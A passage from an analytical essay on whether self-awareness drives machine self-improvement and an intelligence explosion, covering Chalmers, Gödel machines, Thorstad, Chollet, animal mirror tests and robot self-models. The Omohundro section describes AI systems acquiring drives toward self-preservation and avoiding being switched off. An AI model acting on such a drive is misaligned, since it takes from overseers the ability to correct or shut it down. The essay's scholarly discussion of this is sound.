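Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It starts with any capacity G, such as programming ability, for which a more capable system can build a proportionately more capable successor. As G grows, so does any other capacity H that a large enough increase in G can always raise. Self-awareness could be an H, growing as machines get better at design, or it might not grow at all. The popular claim is true only if self-awareness is part of G.

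Chalmers's defeaters include wars and accidents, shortages of energy or money, governments that forbid the research, and unwillingness to pursue it. When he asked cadets and staff at the US Military Academy whether the government might try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first. He thought the most likely defeaters were motives, including those of the machines. An AI+ might be intelligent enough to realise that creating a successor was not in its interests. It would need some notion of itself to reach that conclusion, so self-awareness would slow or stop improvement, as it did in Good's story of the machine that feared for its job.

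### The Gödel machine

Chalmers argued about what capable systems could do without describing how one would work. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the IDSIA institute in Switzerland, had already designed a self-improving machine on paper, and self-knowledge is essential to it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber said that such machines in a certain sense formalize Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion. The machine works as follows:

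1. It starts with a problem-solving program, which need not be a good one, and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It also holds a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, the cost of each operation, its environment, its goal and its own starting code. This self-description is not circular, any more than a program that prints its own text is.
3. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. These programs can read any part of the machine's code and propose a replacement for it.
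4. The searcher is looking for a proof that switching to the replacement now has a higher expected utility, given the goal, than leaving the code as it is.
5. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch. The replacement may rewrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher has to prove that u(switch now) > u(keep searching). The right-hand side accounts for every better replacement the searcher might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting for one is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal relative to the machine's goal and axioms, provided the axioms are consistent.

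Its self-description lets a Gödel machine reason about its own proof searcher and, in principle, remove any slowness in it. Marcus Hutter, a colleague of Schmidhuber's, had designed similar problem solvers with a fixed proof searcher, so any slowness in the searcher was permanent. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Schmidhuber made a larger claim in 2005, in another paper called *Gödel Machines*. He wrote that nobody had shown that consciousness is useful for solving problems, and that the Gödel machine might do so. He called the machine "conscious" or "self-aware" because it can inspect and modify its entire behaviour, and said this was why it was an optimal problem solver. Self-awareness in this sense means having a complete self-model and the ability to modify oneself, so Schmidhuber's theorem would hold even if the machine felt nothing.

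The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the machine would improve. It guarantees that any rewrite the machine makes is good, but the machine might never make any. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and that in some environments it could never prove anything useful.

His separate guarantee about search time is little help in practice. The searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the right program has 50 instructions, each of ten possible kinds, its share is one part in 10⁵⁰. Under the guarantee, the search may still take roughly 10⁵⁰ times as long as that program alone, which on any real computer could be far longer than the age of the universe.

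A Gödel machine's rewrites also don't have to make it more intelligent. Schmidhuber describes environments where the most rewarding behavior is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would have used perfect self-knowledge to make a provably optimal rewrite that left it less intelligent.

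Chalmers was struck by how far the implementation of Gödel machines lagged behind the theory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent program based on the idea, tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

### Omohundro's drives

A Gödel machine improves itself because its designer built it to look for improvements. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems of any kind would converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann had described in his work on economics, which chooses whatever action has the best expected result for its goals. He thought such an agent would have natural drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity.

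These drives depend little on a system's goal. A system that plays chess and a system that looks for new drugs will both achieve more if they waste less and nobody switches them off. Omohundro expected the efficiency drive to lead a system to better algorithms and more compact data, and to affect which memories and even which logic it used. A system probably could not deliberately speed up its own algorithms, or decide which memories to keep, without some representation of them. The efficiency drive therefore implies at least a partial self-model. Self-preservation implies another kind, in which the system represents itself as something that can be damaged.

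If this is right, a machine would acquire self-knowledge because it had goals and was capable enough to see that self-knowledge would help achieve them. The popular claim is instead that a machine would first become self-aware and then want to improve itself as a result.

But Omohundro's argument is about what a system has reason to do, which it may not be able to do. A chess program would win more games if it rewrote its search routine, but it has no representation of that routine and can only make chess moves. A more capable system could often satisfy its drive for efficiency without studying itself, by buying faster computers or paying an engineer. The drives can also conflict, since a system with a drive to preserve itself has a reason to be careful about rewriting its own code and a stronger reason to hesitate before building a rival.

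### Is a self-model necessary, or enough?

Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who commented on Chalmers's paper, held that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers objected that engineers might emulate a brain by brute force and understand it only later, when they could experiment on the emulation. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, without knowledge of human minds. The same reply applies to a machine designer, which could train a successor with a learning algorithm without understanding how either of them thinks.

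Even when improvement relies on blueprints, a machine does not need its own. Two machines, A and B, could each have the other's complete blueprints and none of their own. A could improve B, the improved B could improve A, and they could continue in turns for as long as they found improvements, though neither would have a self-model. The pair could fairly be described as having a self-model split between its two halves, but by the same standard every software company that keeps its own source code is self-aware.

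A machine could also work on a copy of itself. It would then need to know its own design, but not that the design was its own. A copy may be easier to study. Schmidhuber had to deal with the problem that some parts of a running computer's memory, such as the pointer that marks the next instruction, change while the computer is reading them. A designer with a copy can stop it before reading its memory.

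It is not obvious, then, what the "self" in "self-knowledge" contributes. The most likely answer is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. An engineer who notices that she is confused, or that she always underestimates a certain kind of problem, does better work, and the same could be true of a machine. But this helps her as much with bridges as with brains, and it doesn't require her to know how her neurons are connected. Metacognition might well make a machine more capable, as a better memory would, but it has no special connection to redesigning itself.

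A self-model is not enough for self-improvement either, since, as Minsky noted, a machine must also recognise improvements. Rice's theorem in computer science is a more exact version of this point. It states that no general procedure can decide from any program's code whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A machine could therefore know every line of its own code and still have no general method for telling which changes would improve it.

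Schmidhuber answers that Rice's theorem is about infinitely many cases, while a real machine only has to deal with the limited number of events in its lifetime. Some improvements are also easy to prove. If the machine finds a way to double the speed of a subroutine it uses constantly, it hardly needs a deep theory to know the change is worthwhile. But such improvements mostly make a program faster at what it already does. Nobody knows how to write down, let alone prove, the statement that a certain change to a large neural network will make it a better chemist. To find out, engineers have to make the change and test the result.

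### Theories that give consciousness work to do

Some scientific theories, however, hold that consciousness has a function. The most influential is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. For example, a driver on a familiar road can steer while thinking about dinner, but when a ball rolls out in front of the car, vision, memory and planning have to work together to respond.

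If the theory is right, a mind needs consciousness to apply everything it knows to an unfamiliar problem, and designing a better mind is a very unfamiliar problem. A machine without a workspace might excel at many narrow tasks but never combine those skills to do research. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, but that would not remove the need for consciousness, since only a conscious machine, or something very like one, could produce the behaviour.

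Michael Timothy Bennett's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), links intelligence and self-awareness more closely. Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to adapt. He argues that living things sort the world by what attracts and repels them, and that felt qualities such as the smell of coffee are made of these valuations. In his account, phenomenal consciousness begins when a system learns a simple representation of itself in the same terms, and a more complex one lets it communicate what it is conscious of. Bennett concludes that philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing, are impossible. If he is right, any machine with the full range of human abilities would also have experiences.

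The experiments in Bennett's thesis provide evidence about how to learn efficiently, but they do not test whether consciousness helps. They compare two preferences that a learning system might have when several rules fit its data. A system that preferred the rule placing the weakest constraints on what could happen generalised at 110 to 500 percent of the rate of one that preferred the simplest rule. Bennett explained that he had not built a conscious machine "because that seemed like overkill for a thesis". Testing whether consciousness helps would require comparing systems with and without the kind of self he describes.

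If these theories are nonetheless correct, a machine would have to be conscious to do AI research, and the popular claim would be right that awareness and ability are connected. But consciousness would be one requirement for competent research, like memory, and a competent researcher would not necessarily be able to make itself superintelligent. Human researchers already have a workspace, and it does not give them access to the wiring of their brains.

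Chalmers adds that even if consciousness helps to produce behaviour, there is little reason to think a machine could not emulate its role. Engineers can build a program whose parts broadcast information to one another, and Pinker said in 2008 that machines were already conscious in roughly this sense. Whether such a program has subjective experience is a separate question, and the answer would not change what the program could do.

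### From improvement to explosion

Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to count as an explosion. Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years.

Advocates of the hypothesis therefore often assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the total approaches infinity at a definite date. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, not just a trend that has held so far. According to a famous model from 1960, the world's population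 was growing hyperbolically and would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

It is fair to ask for evidence, but one can accept an intelligence explosion without accepting the extreme models. Chalmers allowed decades for each step and needed growth to continue only until machines were far beyond people. Going from human level to a thousand times human level in twenty years would easily meet his criteria, and would be extraordinary. Thorstad's objection is most damaging to the popular claim, which usually predicts an explosion within days or hours.

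Like Hanson, Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Drug research and chip-making both show this pattern. He says replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it. Small declines in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

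The best reply accepts all of this but points to the number of researchers. In the past, discoveries about chips did not create more chip researchers. If AI systems do the research, better AI means more research, and progress can speed up even as each discovery gets harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* discusses an economic version of this reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still reinforce itself as long as the returns to new ideas fall slowly enough.

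In such models, doubling both the machine workers and their equipment would double output, even without any new ideas, and the machines could spend that output on more machines. So diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on how quickly returns diminish, as it did for Hanson's engineer, and argument alone cannot settle that.

Thorstad's third worry is bottlenecks. If one-tenth of the work in a process cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. In AI research the slow part might be building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. An optimist can answer that a tenfold speedup would still turn a decade of research into a year. A capable designer might also find a way around the slow step. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping", where a designer spots a promising but distant region of possible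 minds and jumps to it instead of improving the present design bit by bit. That is plausible for a slow algorithm but less so for a factory, because someone still has to build the new design.

Physical limits may also slow improvement. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that the energy running through a chip can overheat it. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them, because it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. He also thinks that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. These arguments make superintelligence look possible, but they do not show that machines could reach it quickly, especially if each generation needed new mines and power stations. Hardware limits are also a problem for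 the reply about the number of researchers, since a rapidly growing population of machine workers needs a rapidly growing supply of hardware.

Thorstad's most original objection is that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow much faster than exponentially.

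Whether improvement looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favour, whatever the players' level. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly by its rating, but exponentially by its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers anticipated this problem and conceded that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it. The measure that matters for an intelligence explosion is how much a system adds to the design of the next one, which transistor counts and chess ratings don't capture.

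### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the Google engineer François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on having the right body, surroundings and culture, so a mind could not become more intelligent just by improving its own brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long at the bottom of the sea, and a child who grows up without other people does not develop normal human abilities. Chollet thought that most of what a clever person can do comes from their civilisation's language, books and tools. He also argued that no single brain has ever designed a more intelligent one, and that science as a whole has progressed at a fairly steady rate even though it improves its own tools.

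Chalmers had already answered a similar objection from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who said his argument neglected embodiment and culture. He replied that if these are crucial to intelligence, engineers can build them in, by giving an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. Language models already learn from a large part of what human culture has written down, so a new machine does not have to start without that knowledge. Science may advance at a steady pace partly because scientists take decades to train and nobody can copy them.

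This reply shows that superintelligence is possible even if Chollet is right about what intelligence is. It gives less support to the idea that superintelligence would come quickly. A simulated world can run faster than the real one, but it contains only what its designers knew to put in, so a machine would still have to wait for experiments to learn new facts, as More had said. This weakens the popular claim most, because that claim relies on the machine finding improvements by examining itself. If Chollet is even partly right, many of the improvements it needs would have to come from better instruments, more experience and other minds to work with.

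## Comparison with humans and other animals

Humans are the only beings that almost everyone agrees are self-aware, and the only ones that design computers. Bringsjord remarks that people bootstrap themselves past their limits while animals apparently cannot, which might suggest that the two are connected. If self-awareness increases ability, animals that recognise themselves should be noticeably more capable than similar animals that do not, and children should start to learn differently at about the age when they begin to recognise themselves.

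### The mirror test

Researchers usually test animals for self-awareness with a method that the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, using chimpanzees. An experimenter puts a coloured mark where the animal can see it only in a mirror, such as on its throat. The animal passes if it tries to touch or remove the mark on its own body, and does so only when the mirror is there. Many animals first treat the reflection as a stranger and threaten it. Some then make unusual movements, apparently to check whether the reflection copies them, and a few go on to inspect parts of their bodies that they cannot normally see.

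An animal that passes the mirror test seems to have a self-model, but only of its body, and it need not know anything about how its brain works. The psychologist Alain Morin argues that it may not even need a lasting idea of itself, since it could match the movements it feels to those it sees in the mirror.

Researchers have reported that dolphins, elephants and a few birds, as well as great apes, can pass the mirror self-recognition test, but many of these results are fragile. Two of five magpies passed in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008), but none of eight passed when another team repeated the test, according to *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022). Four of six Indian house crows passed in one test, and none of five in a later one. Most recently, *Evidence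 for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Reiss, 2026) reported that one adult female in a group of four belugas passed one of a series of mark tests. *Self-Recognition in Animals* (Gallup and Anderson, 2020) accepted the evidence only for humans and some great apes.

Failures on the mirror test are hard to interpret too. Gorillas failed many times, possibly because they avoid looking one another in the face, but Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed. Dogs show little interest in mirrors but pass a version of the test that uses smell. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) write in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that even in great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30 to 40 percent of individuals pass. They think the others are more likely to be indifferent to the mark than to lack self-awareness.

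### A fish that passes

Experiments by Masanori Kohda's group in Osaka have caused most of the recent argument. The group tested cleaner wrasse, reef fish a few centimetres long that eat parasites off larger fish, by marking their throats with a brown spot that looks like a parasite. In two of the group's studies, 37 of 38 fish scraped their throats on a rock or the tank floor after seeing the spot in a mirror. None of the ten fish given a blue or green spot did.

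Gallup objected that wrasse are hardwired to be preoccupied with such spots. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, he suggested that the fish might have mistaken their reflection for another fish and scraped their throats to tell it that it had a parasite. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), thought it took a generous interpretation to see the fish's behaviour as self-inspection.

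Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) answered with photographs in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*. Fish that had passed the mirror test became less aggressive toward pictures of their own face, even on a stranger's body, but stayed aggressive toward a stranger's face on their own body. In another experiment, the group painted a brown spot on the throat in each photograph. Unmarked fish scraped their own throats when the picture was of themselves, but not when it was of a stranger. This is difficult to explain if, as Gallup suggests, the fish were signalling to another fish, because they should then have signalled to the stranger too. The fish also could not have been matching movements, because a photograph doesn't move.

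The wrasse also seem to need little practice. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror, and six tried to remove the mark within two hours. These experiments all come from one group, and their interpretation is still disputed, as Tierwelt's *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (2026) reported at the end of November.

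### Do animals that pass have more general ability?

Esther Herrmann and colleagues assembled the Primate Cognition Test Battery in 2007 to compare species fairly. Some of its 16 tasks are about the physical world, such as tracking food under moving cups or choosing the larger quantity. Others are social, such as following a person's gaze or learning from a demonstration.

Chimpanzees, whose brains are almost six times as large as those of macaques, pass the mirror test, which macaques generally fail. But *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as great apes on the battery's tasks. According to *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020), chimpanzees outperformed the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. Fichtel and colleagues also tested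 lemurs, which have much smaller brains, and found that they matched monkeys and apes on the social tasks but did worse on the physical ones.

Ravens are a still better test because they are famous for their intelligence, yet none of the ten that Vanhooland and colleagues marked showed any sign of recognising itself. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues gave eight other ravens an adapted battery of cognitive tests. These ravens performed much like chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, cause and effect, and social tasks.

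However, Vanhooland and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees that showed signs of self-recognition did better than other chimpanzees on social tasks. Self-recognition may help with such tasks, but an unusually curious or attentive chimpanzee would probably do better on both the social tasks and tests of self-recognition. The battery may also miss real differences, since its tasks have to be easy enough for lemurs to attempt. *Where's the cookie?* (2018) used only tasks about tracking hidden food, and apes beat monkeys on four of the five variants.

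Kohda and colleagues would object to this comparison. They think macaques and ravens may well be self-aware and fail the mirror test because they don't care about the mark. If so, self-awareness probably goes back to a common ancestor of land vertebrates and most modern fish. Sogawa and colleagues put its origin at least 450 million years ago. Almost every vertebrate since then would have been self-aware, yet only humans have built computers. If Gallup was right instead, the ability belongs to great apes, and chimpanzees share it with us. On either view, self-recognition does not separate human engineers from other animals.

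### Children

Children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, though in some cultures this happens considerably later. They have some sense of self much earlier. Amir and colleagues note that infants can tell their own touch from someone else's, apparently from birth. Other parts of self-awareness come later, and children generally don't understand that another person's beliefs may differ from their own until they are four or five.

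Vanhooland and colleagues report that mirror recognition emerges in a child's second year, together with the ability to imitate and to act for another's benefit. Toddlers' vocabularies also grow quickly at around this age. A child who can imitate and talk can learn much better from other people, so faster learning after 18 months would not show that self-recognition had caused it.

Herrmann and colleagues gave their battery of physical and social tasks to children aged two and a half, about a year after most would have passed the mirror test. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks and much better on the social ones. If self-recognition had transformed their general reasoning, one would expect them to do better on both. However, chimpanzees can also recognise themselves, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-recognition. Following the same children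 month by month would be more informative. If self-recognition speeds up learning, children who develop it late should fall behind at first and then catch up.

Passing the mirror test may not mark the start of self-awareness. Toddlers and adults who had never seen a mirror recognised themselves within minutes of their first look, so they were presumably self-aware already. A machine that passes a new test of self-awareness could also have been self-aware before it took the test.

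### Metacognition in people

The popular claim depends on a more useful kind of self-knowledge than recognising one's own face, and metacognition is a better candidate. For example, a student who realises that she has not really learned a chapter can go back to it, change her method, or spend less time on a chapter she already knows.

People with better metacognition tend to do better in their studies. *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* (2025) describes a consensus that this association is strong, and quotes researchers who hold that training metacognition has repeatedly raised achievement. But *Cognitive control and metacognitive awareness* (2025) cites one study of university students that found no relationship between metacognitive awareness and grades, and another in which it explained 31 percent of the variation in grades, a correlation of about 0.56. Motivation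 may account for some of the association, because students who want to do well are more likely to check their work.

*Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance* (2022) describes research that followed young adolescents over time and found that metacognition contributed to learning partly independently of intelligence. This is probably the best evidence from people that a form of self-awareness adds to ability, so it is reasonable to look for the same benefit in language models.

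But there are reasons to expect the benefit of metacognition to level off. Suppose a student has 100 foreign words to learn and already knows 60 of them. If she can't tell which ones she knows and studies them all equally, she spends 60 percent of her time on words she already knows. With perfect judgement, she could study only the other 40 and finish two and a half times as fast. To learn this list any faster, she would need a better memory or a better teacher. Metacognition could help again with the next subject, or in choosing which subject to study. But runaway improvement would require each gain in self-monitoring to make the next gain easier, and a correlation between metacognition and grades cannot show that this happens.

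### Small changes in brains, large changes in power

Advocates of the intelligence explosion have mostly drawn on human evolution. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that people can do much more than chimpanzees, with brains only a few times larger. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that intelligence does not get drastically harder to improve as it increases. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brains did not have to grow a hundredfold.

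Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection should then favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Brains instead grew over human evolution, which suggests that extra thinking remained worth the energy even as brains became more efficient. Since natural selection has no foresight, Yudkowsky expects researchers who can improve themselves to do much better.

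This is reasonable evidence against the idea that improvements in intelligence always run out quickly, but it doesn't measure how fast the returns change. Yudkowsky concedes that the growth of the brain provides very little quantitative information. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over this period. If so, steady progress may have required increasingly strong selection, as one would expect if improvements were getting harder.

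A rival explanation, close to Chollet's view of intelligence, attributes much of humans' advantage over other animals to language and accumulated culture. Chimpanzees pass on far less of what they learn. On this view, our ancestors made an enormous one-time gain after they became able to accumulate knowledge. A machine that learns from human writing already has most of that benefit, so making it somewhat more intelligent might not bring another gain as large.

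The children's results fit this explanation fairly well, because their advantage over chimpanzees was in the social skills people use to learn from one another. The timing of human progress fits too. Fossils of early modern humans go back roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and rapid industrial growth less than 300 years ago. Brains changed little during the last of these transitions, while knowledge, population and ways of sharing knowledge changed enormously. People were presumably self-aware the whole time, so self-awareness cannot explain why progress sped up when it did.

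Yudkowsky replies that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that people are close to the limit of sharing knowledge. Human teaching is slow and loses a great deal, whereas machines might pass on complete skills or run thousands of copies of an Einstein. A critic can answer that beginning to share knowledge may have mattered far more than perfecting the process would. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is hard to tell from growth records alone whether a gain of this kind was the last.

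### What people cannot do to their brains

The first of the four links in the popular claim is that self-awareness leads to usable knowledge of one's own design. This did not happen in humans. People cannot observe their own neurons from the inside, so they learned about nerve cells through microscopes, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells fire by experimenting on squid. A program might learn more from the inside, since it can read its own code.

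The human record is much less informative about the later links. As Yudkowsky told Hanson, the people behind past growth could not rewrite their own brains. Scientists also cannot copy themselves to work on the next problem. A program that found a better design might be able to rewrite and copy itself, so the slow pace of human history is weak evidence about how fast it would improve.

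## Experiments on machines given a model of themselves

Engineers can test what difference a self-model makes by building one machine with it and another without it, then comparing how well they perform. This can't be done with people, because nobody can remove a person's self-awareness. Researchers have tried it on machines, with varying care, using robots, small learning programs, image classifiers and, more recently, language models.

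### A robot that works out its own shape

The best-known experiment is the one that Lipson described to Scientific American. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson, then all at Cornell, built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its program did not know how the parts fitted together, and had to work this out from the way the body tilted:

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records the tilt of its body.
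2. The program creates 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body with its parts in some arrangement, and adjusts them until they roughly reproduce the recorded tilt.
3. It searches for a movement on which the candidates disagree as much as possible, since the result will do most to separate good candidates from bad ones.
4. The robot makes that movement and the program revises the candidates. This cycle runs 16 times.
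5. The program tries out ways of walking on the most accurate self-model, and the robot performs the best one.

When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process. The program inferred that the leg was shorter and found a different gait that moved the robot forward.

The group compared this program with two others that chose their movements at random. Each program had 16 movements and about the same computing effort. In 30 runs, the first program found the correct body plan 13 times, against 7 and 8 for the others. After the damage, its average error in estimating the length of the broken leg was 2.2 centimetres, against 5.6 and 4.6.

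These numbers show that a robot learns its shape better by choosing informative movements. They are often taken as evidence for self-models, but all three programs built one. The only control without a self-model was a set of 30 random movement patterns, which moved the robot in no consistent direction, while the gaits from the self-model generally moved it forward. A fairer comparison would have been with a robot that learned to walk by physical trial and error. The group thought this would take hundreds or thousands of trials, but did not test it.

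Later work shows that a self-model is useful for recovering from damage but not always necessary. In Loria's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, a six-legged robot keeps walking after damage by searching a large map of gaits prepared in advance. In *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026), a program without such a map gets nine attempts to control a damaged soft robot with an unfamiliar body. Choosing each attempt based on earlier scores worked better than choosing at random. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) concludes that methods which adjust the controller directly can do very well on a well-defined task, while self-modelling can handle much larger changes to the body.

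Defense One's *Building An Unkillable Robot* (2015) reported that one scientist had called the Cornell robot's behaviour a form of consciousness. It also quoted Bongard, who said more cautiously that it was "still an open question" whether people and animals are conscious in a similar way, by rehearsing actions with a self-image.

### Measuring what a self-model adds

Lipson's group later ran a more direct comparison in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022). They simulated six kinds of robot and gave two learning programs the same amount of data about each. One program learned the task directly by trial and error. The other used its data to build a self-model and then practised inside it. The self-model helped more in robots with more independently moving parts, and differences in that number accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the benefit (R² =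 0.90).

On a real robot with 12 motors and 6,000 recorded steps, the self-model improved performance by 3,000 percent. The percentage is so large partly because the robot never walked without a self-model. A robot that travels 62 centimetres beats one that travels 2 centimetres by 3,000 percent. The difference was less dramatic when the robot used a conventional rhythmic gait. It then walked fairly straight with a self-model and veered off course without one.

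A self-model mainly reduces the amount of real-world data a machine needs. A program can use a few thousand real steps to simulate a million, and it can reuse the same self-model for another task. One simulated robot learned to jump without collecting any new data. But the advantage was greatest when data were scarce, and a robot without a self-model might well catch up if it had unlimited practice in the real world.

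Self-models helped more in the more complicated simulated machines. A defender of the popular claim could argue that they should therefore help an advanced AI a great deal. That may be right, but the trend comes from only six simulated bodies, and the number of joints in a body is weak evidence of how hard it is to redesign a mind.

In a 2019 study by the same group, a robot arm learned a self-model in under 35 hours, accurate to about four centimetres, Columbia Engineering reported. Feedback from the world still mattered a lot to the arm's performance. It put every object in the right place when it could correct its position after each step, but succeeded 44 percent of the time when it had to rely on the self-model alone.

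Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, gave a legged robot a camera and a program that uses a self-model to predict the results of a hundred possible commands before choosing one. After the researchers fitted the robot with a broken leg, its motion no longer matched the predictions. About 30 minutes of random movement produced enough data to retrain the self-model, and the robot could walk forward again. In simulation, a humanoid robot using the same method moved forward almost three times as far as one using a gait generator alone.

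*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) went beyond predicting motion and modelled the whole space a robot's body occupies, so that a program could plan movements that avoid collisions. In an interview with Columbia Engineering, Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", but said this self-awareness was "trivial compared to that of humans".

In all these robots, the self-model represents a body. Once it matches the body closely, improving it further gains little. Retraining after damage restores an ability the robot had before, but does not make the program better at building self-models.

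### Learners that monitor themselves

The University of Maryland group studied metacognition instead. In 2005 Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis described a "metacognitive loop" in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*. A system with this loop notes that something has gone wrong, assesses the problem and puts a response in place, changing how it makes decisions if necessary. One of the group's programs took conversational orders for moving trains. An earlier version could only report that it could not process a request about "the Metro", but the new version detected the unknown word and asked what it meant.

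A year later, Anderson, Oates and colleagues tested the idea in *The metacognitive loop I* (2006) on a program that learned to collect rewards from two corners of an eight-by-eight grid. The program kept a table of how valuable each move from each square had proved. After 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the rewards and measured what share of the maximum possible reward the program collected over the next 10,000 moves. They tested 22 such changes, 20 times each.

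The simplest loop discarded everything it had learned and started again whenever the expected reward failed to appear three times in a row. This helped a great deal after large changes, such as a reward and a penalty trading places, but did harm after small ones. If rewards of 19 and 21 swapped corners, the old habits were still nearly ideal, so discarding them was wasteful. A more sensitive loop responded to the change itself but also overreacted to minor problems, and in some runs it went through three or four strategies. The best version estimated how serious a problem was and responded to minor ones only by exploring more for a while.

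Averaged over all the changes, the ordinary learner scored 0.530, the simplest loop 0.545 and the best loop 0.567, a gain of 7 percent. The group also gave a condition for when a loop is worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of running it:

*D × V > F × I*

Here *D* is the number of real problems detected, *V* the average value of responding to one, *F* the number of false alarms and *I* the average loss from each. A program that already does well in a stable world has few real problems to detect, so self-monitoring can do little to improve its performance.

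In the DARPA workshop's terms, this is self-monitoring without explicit self-awareness. The program tracked its income, but it had no representation of how it learned. The researchers wrote its rules and thresholds, which stayed the same however long it ran. Monitoring could therefore help the program recover faster from each change, but the program could not improve the way it recovered.

The same idea now works in more complicated settings. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walking figure. The program detected that its predictions were failing and started to relearn. Most measures were approaching their old levels within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time.

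But self-monitoring can also be useless. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) tested a program that looked for food while avoiding predators. Xie gave it three additions inspired by theories of consciousness: a monitor of its own confidence and surprise, a predictor of its own future internal states, and a learned sense of how much time had passed. Over 20 runs in each condition, the additions produced no significant benefit. Their outputs had become almost constant, and the program had learned to ignore them.

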